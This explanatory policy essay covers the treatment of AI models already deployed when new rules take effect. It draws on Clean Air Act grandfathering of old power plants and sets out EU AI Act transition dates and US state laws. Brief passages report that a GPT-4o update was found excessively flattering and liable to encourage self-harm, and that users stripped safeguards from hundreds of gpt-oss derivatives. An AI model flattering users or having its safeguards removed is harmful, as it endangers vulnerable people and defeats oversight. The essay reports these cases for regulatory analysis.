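# AI models already in use when new restrictions take effect

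## What the installed base of AI models is and what a new rule can do about it

The installed base of a product is all the copies already in use when a new rule takes effect. Suppose a legislature restricts a certain kind of AI model, and by the day the law takes effect, several thousand companies, universities and public agencies have already downloaded a model of that kind. Some run it on their own servers and others on rented machines. A few have altered it and published the result, while others tried it once and left the file on a disk. The law can forbid the developer to publish a successor, but legislators must also decide what these holders have to do and determine whether anyone could enforce those requirements.

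The case is invented, but governments have been moving towards it. In July 2026, Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI models, which American firms were adopting to cut costs (Cooper, 2026). According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October Washington had turned to procurement bans and technical defences and had imposed no blanket ban.

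### Where the copies are and who can switch them off

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, so what a law can do about a given copy depends mostly on who holds it.

With a hosted model, the owner keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, through a chat page or a programming interface. The owner can watch usage, cut off a customer, change the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, lists these controls and notes that a developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter.

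*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and has more than 3 million downloads a month.

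A government that wants a hosted model withdrawn needs to deal with only one company, provided the weights have not leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model everywhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an owner can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open weights itself, so it has some reason to play this down.

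Many individual copies do have someone who can stop them. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers soon offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison 2026). Each could end its service if a regulator ordered it to. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove files. Firms like these are chokepoints if most use of a product passes through a few of them. Tse and colleagues count distribution platforms and the organisations that deploy models as the main means of control left after release.

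Delisting and licences can only partly restrict the use of models already released. Delisting a model deters casual users, but determined ones find a copy elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Licences help only against holders who fear a lawsuit. Kimi K3's licence requires larger firms that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

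A derivative model is made by training another model's weights further, by merging or compressing them, or by training a new model on the old one's outputs. Adapting a model generally takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, and NTIA notes that compressing or merging needs no new data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions appeared whose safeguards users had removed. Only the people who hold or host a derivative can switch it off, and the original developer may not know it exists. A law that names a model also has to say whether it covers derivatives, because otherwise a holder could escape it by making a small change to the model and renaming it.

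Some copies on laptops and phones are among the easiest to reach. Google's Chrome browser puts a small model, Gemini Nano, on users' computers. 9to5Google (2026) described it as a 4 GB file named weights.bin, which Chrome downloads in the background without warning. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version each time it starts and switches to it without interruption. Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs short or when an employer's policy disables the feature, even in the middle of a session. Google built this system for maintenance, but could also use it to carry out a legal order on any machine that still receives updates. A user who had copied the file elsewhere would still have that copy.

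### What a rule-maker can choose

A rule-maker has six broad options for existing copies, and a law can combine them.

- It can exempt them from all or part of the rule, which lawyers call grandfathering. An exemption needs a test of substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the law treats the old product as new.
- It can set a transition period, a fixed time in which holders must bring existing copies into line or withdraw them, as the EU's AI Act does for some models already on the market.
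- It can issue a removal order, which names a product and obliges organisations to take it out of the systems where it is installed.
- It can run a buyback and pay holders to surrender their copies, though the seller of a file can keep a duplicate.
- It can require a patch, a change that the supplier issues after release to correct a fault in copies already in use.
- It can leave the copies in place and monitor them, for instance through reports from hosts and download sites.

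### How fast an installed base shrinks

Even if a law leaves existing copies alone, they go out of use as their holders move to something else. A simple stock-and-flow model gives the pace. Let S0 be the number of copies running on the day the rule takes effect. Suppose that holders retire a constant share of the remaining copies in each unit of time, at a rate λ, and that nobody installs new ones. The number still running at time t is then

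S(t) = S0·e^(−λt)

and the half-life, the time in which the stock falls by half, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ.

In a hypothetical stock of 10,000 running copies, holders retire half of the remaining copies each year. Here λ is 0.693 a year, and the stock falls to 5,000 after one year, 2,500 after two and 1,250 after three. It reaches 100 after a little over six and a half years.

A legislature choosing between an exemption and a deadline needs to know how quickly organisations replace their models, because that rate determines how much use a deadline would prevent. If use is measured in copy-years (one copy running for one year) and every holder obeys a deadline at time T, the deadline prevents a share e^(−λT) of the total use that would occur under an exemption. With a half-life of one year, a three-year transition period prevents only an eighth of that use, because the rest happens before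 the deadline. With a half-life of ten years, about 8,100 copies are still running after three years, and the same deadline prevents about 81% of the use.

If people keep installing 1,000 new copies a year in the first example, about 2,500 are running after three years instead of 1,250. The number of running copies then levels off near 1,440, the yearly inflow divided by λ, and falls no further unless the inflow or λ changes.

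### Copies running and copies obtainable

The formula suits boilers better than model files, because a boiler eventually wears out and is scrapped for good, while weights do not wear out. An organisation that stops running a model may well leave the file on a backup disk, and anybody with access to it can make ten thousand more copies at almost no cost. S(t) counts only running copies and leaves out obtainable copies, which somebody could still fetch and start up.

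Enforcement affects the two numbers very differently. Suppose that all 10,000 holders are ordered to delete the file, and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping it. Compliance of 99.9% would be very effective at reducing use, but about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.999^10,000, or roughly one in 22,000. One surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again if its holder shares it.

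Running a large model is much harder than storing it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, so it fits on a single two-terabyte disk. To run it, one user needed two machines with eight Nvidia data-centre chips each (*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, Hugging Face). At about $32,000 a chip, the price given in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the chips alone would cost about $512,000, though a holder can also rent them.

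Solaiman and colleagues make a related distinction between a model being available and people having real access to it, which takes hardware, money and skill. In their examples, DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from China, needed chips worth $256,000, while a small version of its sister model R1 could run on a personal computer.

This gives a regulator some leverage even though the files are permanent. NTIA notes, in discussing takedown requests, that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners a regulator can identify and locate. A rule can therefore reduce the use of such a model without recovering the weights. When a model runs on a laptop, there may be no intermediary firm to regulate, and more models can run on laptops as compression improves.

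### Why drafters look forward

An early American proposal shows how the difficulty of recalling models affects how a rule is drafted. In August 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) presented a new advocacy group that wanted a federal authority to license advanced AI. The group's first definition of "frontier AI" included any model that scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, or that was trained on more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text).

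Critics objected at once. One searched Hugging Face for Llama 2, then the leading open-weight model, found 3,276 entries, and concluded that the government would have to review every one. A representative of the Center for AI Policy replied, in a comment labelled as personal opinion, "We're going to make sure to exempt existing open source models." The representative called it "intractable" to withdraw models already released and said the group aimed to keep the frontier of open models from advancing. The group also dropped the criterion based on training data.

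There are good reasons for that choice. Another participant in the discussion argued that nobody could enforce a licence requirement on everyone who wanted to adapt Llama 2, and that an unenforced law damages the credibility of whoever passed it. The benefit would also have been small, since the Center for AI Policy itself thought that probably no model of the time could cause a catastrophe. Finally, the people who had built on Llama 2 had done so before any licence existed.

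The first argument against exempting all existing models is that "intractable" describes the files much better than it describes their use. A full exemption would also give up the chance to regulate the hosts, download sites and public agencies that a rule could reach. In the discussion, the group also worried that if governments halted AI development worldwide, somebody could still build more advanced AI from the best open model.

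The exemption also needs a cutoff. The group set its test-score threshold just above Llama 2's 68.9%, reasoning that restricting weaker models achieves little while anyone can use Llama 2. It expected that it might raise the threshold if better open models came out before the law passed. By that reasoning, every new release adds to the exempt models while the legislature deliberates. Each release also means reassessing whether existing models are harmless. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

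An exemption can even slow the decline it depends on. If the law makes newer models scarce or expensive but exempts old models, holders have a reason to keep them, and λ falls.

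## Old power plants exempted from the US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act provides the best-measured example of an exemption that slows the retirement of old equipment. Since 1970 it has set strict national emission limits for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones, and economists have estimated how much longer the old plants ran as a result.

### What the 1970 and 1977 laws required

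The 1970 act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission standards for new sources of pollution. It left existing plants to the states, whose rules were usually looser. The national limit for sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain, was 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. The limit applied to coal boilers above 73 megawatts whose construction began after 1971, and owners could meet it by burning low-sulphur coal.

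In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process with much tougher conditions. Large new boilers also had to emit up to 90% less than their fuel would otherwise release. In practice the owner had to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates of $25 million to $150 million for fitting a scrubber to a 100-megawatt boiler. Permits for new coal boilers took more than 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014.

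Congress expected the exemption to end on its own. Legislators believed a plant lasted about 30 years, and New Source Review also applied to an old plant once its owner substantially modified it. But over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues.

### Why an exemption keeps old plants running

In an invented example, an old plant produces electricity at a cost of 40 a unit, and the cost rises by 1 each year as the plant wears out. A new plant costs 45 a unit, including construction, so the owner replaces the old plant in year 5, when its cost reaches 45. If the law requires pollution controls costing 10 a unit, but only on new plants, a new plant costs 55 a unit and the old one stays cheaper until year 15.

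More generally, let O be the old plant's cost today, g its yearly increase, N the cost of a new plant and c the cost of the controls. Replacement pays once O + gt = N + c, so it happens at

t = (N + c − O)/g

and the exemption delays it by c/g, here ten years. If a stricter standard raises the cost of controls to 15, the old plant runs until year 20. If the law covers old plants as well and a retrofit also costs 10, the old plant starts at 50 and replacement stays at year 5. The delay comes from treating the two plants differently.

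The effect on pollution depends on how much each plant emits. Suppose the old plant emits 10 tonnes a year, a new one without controls 6, and a new one with controls 1. From year 5 to year 15, the exempt plant emits 4 tonnes a year more than its replacement would have emitted without the law, or 40 tonnes in total. After year 15, the law cuts emissions by 5 tonnes a year, so it takes until year 23 to offset the extra 40 tonnes.

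*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) derives the same delay from standard investment theory, and predicts the worst results where equipment wears out and becomes obsolete slowly. Stavins adds that scrubbers cost money to run, so utilities have a reason to use their old plants more and their new ones less. He also says that owners put off improvements that might end the exemption, even when these would save fuel.

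Model weights do not wear out, so for an AI model g would come almost entirely from obsolescence, as newer models do the same work better or for less. While newer models improve quickly, even costly requirements on them would delay replacement only briefly. But if a rule keeps newer models off the market, holders of older models have nothing to switch to, and the delay may last as long as the rule.

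### What the measurements found

Howard Gruenspecht tested the idea on cars in 1982. New emission standards for the 1981 model year applied only to new cars and raised their price. Gruenspecht estimated how strongly prices affect sales and scrapping, combined this with a separate estimate of the standards' cost, and calculated total emissions with and without the standards. According to Stavins, the results showed sales of new cars falling by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbons were 15% below. The increases were small and temporary, but cars are replaced much faster than power plants.

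Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) used data on electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that regulation had raised the average age of plants by more than 22%. They mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s, so an older plant may not have been much dirtier than its replacement. Maloney and Brady (1988) also found that regulation delayed retirement, but concluded that the delay harmed the environment.

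Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, used records of about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87% of them were exempt. In his model, each owner decides every year whether to scrap a boiler, what kind to replace it with, whether to add a scrubber and which coal to burn, knowing that replacement ends the exemption. He fitted the model to the records and used it to simulate other laws.

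In Heutel's simulations, ending the exemption in 1985 led owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulphur dioxide emissions were about 60% lower than under the actual law. Keeping the exemption but making the standard for new boilers 10% stricter led owners to scrap fewer old ones, as the theory predicts. Emissions still fell by 10%, because the new boilers that owners no longer built would have burned coal.

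Older boilers were more likely to be exempt, so Heutel relied on boilers between 15 and 25 years old, some exempt and some not, to separate the effect of exemption from that of age. He could not find out why only some of these were exempt. Some owners may have bargained with regulators over the official starting date, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, asked whether fear of losing their exemption led owners to invest less in coal plants when the government enforced New Source Review more vigorously. According to Heutel, they found lower capital spending but no effect on operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions.

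*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 draft, is the newest test of how exemption affects retirement. It compared exempt boilers with those under New Source Review and accounted for state sulphur rules, which earlier work had left out. Exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. These figures imply that about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year, compared with 4% without the exemption. At constant rates, half the boilers would retire within 43 years instead of 17. The study estimates that the additional sulphur dioxide does up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

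Coysh and colleagues (2020), in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, examined coal-fired units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012 and also found that units retired later where the gap between old-plant and new-plant rules was wider. However, Heutel cites a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant difference in the age of equipment between US states with and without exemptions.

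The studies disagree about emissions partly because they compare the law with different alternatives. There is good evidence that exempting old plants left the air dirtier than a rule for all plants would have, but much weaker evidence that the law left the air dirtier than no rule at all. Gruenspecht found this second effect only for some pollutants and a few years, and Heutel notes that Nelson and colleagues estimated emissions would have been 34.6% higher without regulation.

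### Reasons for exempting old plants, and the replies

Congress had reasons for the exemption. Owners had invested under the old rules, and Hsu (2006) records the argument that a sudden change would frustrate their expectations and discourage investment. Building pollution controls into a new plant is also generally cheaper than retrofitting an old one. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, adds that owners who had complied with an earlier rule by installing a scrubber would pay the full price of a better one but reduce pollution only by the difference between the two.

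The third reason is political. Owners of existing plants know what a rule will cost them and can organise against it, while future plants have no owners yet. Stavins points out that existing firms may even welcome strict standards for new plants, because these keep competitors out. A legislature that insists on covering everyone may end up with no law. In California, car owners defeated a plan for compulsory retrofits in the 1960s.

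Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, answered the argument from reliance in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He saw no reason to treat the risk of a new law differently from the risk that prices or technology will change, which investors already bear and can manage by insuring or spreading their investments. Relief also distorts what people build. Suppose a plant costs 100 and has an even chance of earning 130 under the current law or 50 under a new rule. Its expected earnings are 90, so nobody builds it. If investors can count on an exemption, it earns 130 either way and they build it. This argument is weaker for a plant built in 1950, whose owner could hardly have foreseen the rules of 1977, than for one built while legislators were debating them.

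Stavins accepts that retrofits often cost more in the short term, but objects that comparing short-term costs ignores the incentive to keep old plants running. The arrangement may also be unfair to owners of new plants, who compete with exempt ones. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Reliance on the old rules supports giving an owner time to recover an investment, but hardly supports an exemption that lasts as long as the owner can keep the plant running. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, counts the treatment of coal plants among the worst results of overly generous transition relief.

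A fixed end date would solve much of this problem if legislators kept to it. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to require old generating units to meet New Source Review within ten years, and Senator Joseph Lieberman also proposed ending the exemption. Congress passed neither bill, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that legislators will be tempted to extend any deadline in return for political support.

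Congress found another way to win owners' consent in 1990, when it created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide that both old and new plants had to hold. It gave existing plants free permits based on their fuel use from 1985 to 1987, and owners kept receiving them after a plant closed. Bialek and colleagues point out that the permits therefore compensated owners without rewarding them for keeping a plant open.

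### What counts as a modification

Under the Clean Air Act, a modification is a physical or operational change to a plant that increases its emissions of a pollutant. EPA exempts routine maintenance, repair and replacement. This exemption is hard to apply because a power plant needs constant repair, and enough repairs amount to a new plant. A similar difficulty arises under AI laws that use a test of substantial modification.

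For years EPA decided case by case, in informal talks with owners, whether work on an old plant counted as routine repair. In 1988 it decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to renovate an ageing plant did not. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990, but rejected EPA's estimate of the increase in emissions, which assumed that the renovated plant would run at full capacity. EPA tightened enforcement during the 1990s, and in 1999 it accused several utilities of passing off major life-extension projects as maintenance. Flatt and Connolly, in *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control*, blame deliberate evasion by some companies. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* blames thousands of pages of confusing EPA guidance. The Heritage paper proposes requiring plants to meet an overall emissions cap after a fixed time, whether or not their owners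 modify them.

To set a clear threshold, the George W. Bush administration proposed treating a replacement as routine if it cost less than 20% of the unit's value. This would have let an owner rebuild much of a plant in stages. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in 2006. Nash and Revesz made a different objection, that the administration's policy encouraged useful upgrades of old plants but discouraged owners from replacing them.

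Courts and agencies have also had to decide how to measure an increase in emissions. A plant that emits 2 tonnes an hour might break down so often that it runs only 5,000 hours a year. If a renovation let it run 7,000 hours at the same hourly rate, its yearly emissions would rise from 10,000 tonnes to 14,000. The renovation would count as a modification under a test based on yearly emissions, but not under one based on the hourly rate. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that EPA could use yearly emissions for New Source Review even though it used the hourly rate for the 1970 standards.

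A bill in the House of Representatives, the *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), would largely reverse that outcome. A change would count only if it raised the plant's maximum hourly emissions rate above the highest level achievable in the previous ten years and also significantly increased yearly emissions. It would also exclude most projects designed to improve reliability or safety, unless EPA found that a higher hourly rate would harm health or the environment. The committee sent the bill to the full House in April 2026. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's existing rule for deciding which changes trigger review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

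EPA is trying to make new plants easier to build. In May 2026 it proposed letting developers build non-emitting structures before they get a permit (Sidley, *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, 2026). This would slightly narrow the gap between old and new plants by shortening the wait for new ones.

In 2024, EPA adopted carbon dioxide limits for existing coal plants, whether or not the plants were modified. It repealed them in September 2026, together with the carbon-capture standard for existing coal plants that undergo a large modification. One reason it gave was that the 2024 requirements would have forced many power plants to retire early (EPA, 2026).

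## Transition rules for existing models in the EU AI Act and US laws

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts some existing products until their makers redesign them, much as the Clean Air Act exempted old power plants. It sets compliance deadlines for others. The Act also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment program, and may contain a model from another company. A system and the model inside it can have different deadlines.

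### The dates in Article 111

Article 111 of the Act contains the transition rules. EU legislators amended it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, sets these dates:

| Existing product | On the market or in service before | What the Act requires |
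|---|---|---|
| AI components of the EU's large border, visa and asylum databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
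| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

Public bodies get the longest deadlines, although regulators can find them more easily than anyone else using existing models. They must eventually comply, while a private employer can keep using a high-risk system indefinitely if the system is unchanged.

The marking rule requires providers to label synthetic content in a form that software can detect. Providers have had to do this from the first day for systems released since 2 August 2026, but had four more months for older systems. The original proposal would have given them until February 2027 for the older systems, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The provider of a hosted image generator can add the marking for every user on its own servers. If people run the generator on their own computers, only those who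 install the new version get the marking.

### An exemption that follows the design

Among high-risk systems, software for hiring, credit scoring and policing faces the December 2027 date, while safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices face the August 2028 date. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the date can keep selling units of the same design in the European Union without new obligations.

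If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment program to a private employer in November 2027, it can sell another 5,000 copies in 2029, and none of them has to meet the high-risk requirements. The Clean Air Act was stricter, because a boiler built after the cutoff had to meet the new standards even if its design was old. In the stock-and-flow model, the EU rule allows an inflow of new exempt copies, so the number in use may not fall at all.

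The July amendment also enlarged the exempt group. The earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints beside the new one, set the cutoff at 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they moved the cutoff to match. Under the old wording, a hiring program first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now it may never have to, and the same is true of any hiring software first sold during those 16 months. Providers could fairly say that they cannot certify a product against standards that do not exist yet. That supports a later deadline but hardly justifies having none.

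A significant change in design ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. This part of the definition gives little guidance for exempt systems, which have never had one. Providers update software far more often than utilities rebuild boilers, so they will have to decide repeatedly whether an update is a significant change. Some may put off replacing an old model with a safer one to keep the exemption, as power-plant owners put off improvements.

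### Prohibitions that cover every system

Article 5 bans certain practices, including some forms of scoring people by their social behaviour. The European Commission (2025) confirms that these bans apply to all AI systems, whatever their release date.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also covered systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not release a system for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces such material without significant technical modification. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it intends to make such material, so it may keep using a poorly protected image generator for lawful work. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. Which measures are reasonable depends partly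 on how the provider distributed the system, and the European Union gives open-source release as an example.

### What providers of older general-purpose models must do

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. The model must be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

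The provider is usually the company that developed the model and first offered it in the EU. It must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still meet the copyright and training data requirements.

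The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

For a model released before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to do all this. It does not have to withdraw the model. The European Commission also relieves it of having to retrain the model, or make it unlearn particular data, in some circumstances:

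- the provider cannot do this for actions it took in the past;
- some information about the training data is not available;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and training-data summary. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an earlier draft set the deadline and acknowledged the difficulties but was less explicit about what providers had to do.

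This relief is sensible for a model whose training ended years ago, since removing the influence of particular documents could mean repeating much of the training. It also favours careless record-keepers, because a company that kept no list of its sources can explain that the information is missing, while one that kept a full list has to summarise it. The Commission can dispute the explanation, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

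Much of the use of these older models will happen before the August 2027 deadline. If holders retire half of the running copies each year, a quarter of the copies running in August 2025 will still be running at the deadline, and a quarter of all use from August 2025 onwards will come after it.

### A model from 2024 and its derivative from 2026

Suppose a developer released an open-weight language model in the EU in June 2024, after training it with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough compute to make it a general-purpose model, but it is below the threshold for systemic risk. If the model's licence is free and open, the developer must have a copyright policy and a training-data summary by August 2027. People who downloaded the model don't take on a provider's duties just by having a copy.

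In March 2026 another company releases model B, which it made by training model A further. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the further training must use more than a third of the compute (the amount of arithmetic) used to train the original model. For A, that threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) illustrates the rule with a similar example, in which a "legacy" model is followed by a second model above the one-third threshold.

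If the company used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, it has no duties as a model provider. If it used 1.5 × 10^24, it is the provider of a model released after August 2025 and must comply at once, 17 months before A's developer. Its duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its changes and summarise the data it added.

If A's developer does the same training itself, however, B would be a later version of A and share its 2027 deadline, because the European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle.

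If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For A, this would lower the threshold from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^22 FLOP to modify A would be a provider if it could not estimate A's compute, but not if it could.

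Two weeks before the guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every derivative of an older model should have the same deadline as that model. The law firm thought it "farcical" to regulate a small adjustment before the original model. It also objected that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary, and that someone who modifies a model can hardly document the changes when the original has no documentation yet.

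The Commission nevertheless set a threshold, at one-third of the original model's training compute, which exempts most small modifiers. The documentation objection still applies to the few above it, at least until August 2027. But if every derivative had kept the original model's deadline, a company could have extensively retrained an old model and released the result without any of these duties for up to two years.

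A more lasting weakness is that compute is a poor measure of a modification's effects. Removing a model's safeguards, as users did with gpt-oss, generally takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It calls the threshold indicative, so it could treat a model with a small but dangerous change as new, though whoever made the change would have little warning.

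Distillation, which trains a new model on an older one's outputs, raises a similar problem. When a company calculates whether its new model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission lets it leave out the compute used to train the older model. A distilled model could therefore have much of the older model's ability while staying below the threshold.

Product rules apply separately. If B's maker builds it into a recruitment program and starts selling that program in September 2026, private employers can use it under the high-risk exemption until the program's design changes significantly. A version intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the company also launches a chatbot based on B that month, it must mark the chatbot's output from the start.

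### The power to withdraw or recall a model

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, and *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it request access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During this dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

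Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request three kinds of measures from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its duties. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

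It is less certain how the Commission's enforcement powers apply to models released before August 2025. A request to comply would be premature before the provider's August 2027 deadline. The wording on recall does not require a breach, so the Commission could argue that it may recall an older model before then. A provider would probably reply that a recall is not "appropriate" before its duties are due.

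The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means any measure meant to stop further supply of a system. Recall means any measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model can do all of this on its own servers, but the provider of an open-weight model can only stop offering the file, ask download sites to remove it and warn the users it knows about.

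If the same definition applies to models, the word "aims" might mean that a provider can comply with a recall by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies remain in use. A recall of open weights would then mainly warn the public and stop official downloads.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. A cloud company that runs somebody else's open-weight model for its customers is not normally the model's provider, although it may be the easiest firm to find. To stop it from running the model, authorities would need to use their separate powers over AI systems. The EU's AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its model, or if the system belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. It can then withdraw or recall the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities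 supervise most other systems, so removing a widely downloaded model from use could require many separate cases in different countries.

### US state laws and the xAI case

California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, applies mainly to future deployments. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model deployed before the law took effect in January 2026 therefore needs no report unless the developer substantially modifies it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also focused on future deployments, requiring large developers to have a safety protocol before they deploy a model. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments modelled on SB 53.

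Another California law, AB 2013, also applies to existing products. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022 (Goodwin, 2026). The summary must cover 12 topics. The law covers systems released more than two and a half years before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024.

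This kind of duty is relatively easy to impose for old models because it applies only to the developer, not to people who hold copies, and the developer can comply even if it has lost control of the weights. However, the law does not stop or change the use of old models.

AB 2013 and the EU guidelines also treat derivatives differently. Under AB 2013, a company counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The maker of model B could therefore have to give Californians a summary after using only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, even though it would have no duties as a model provider in the EU.

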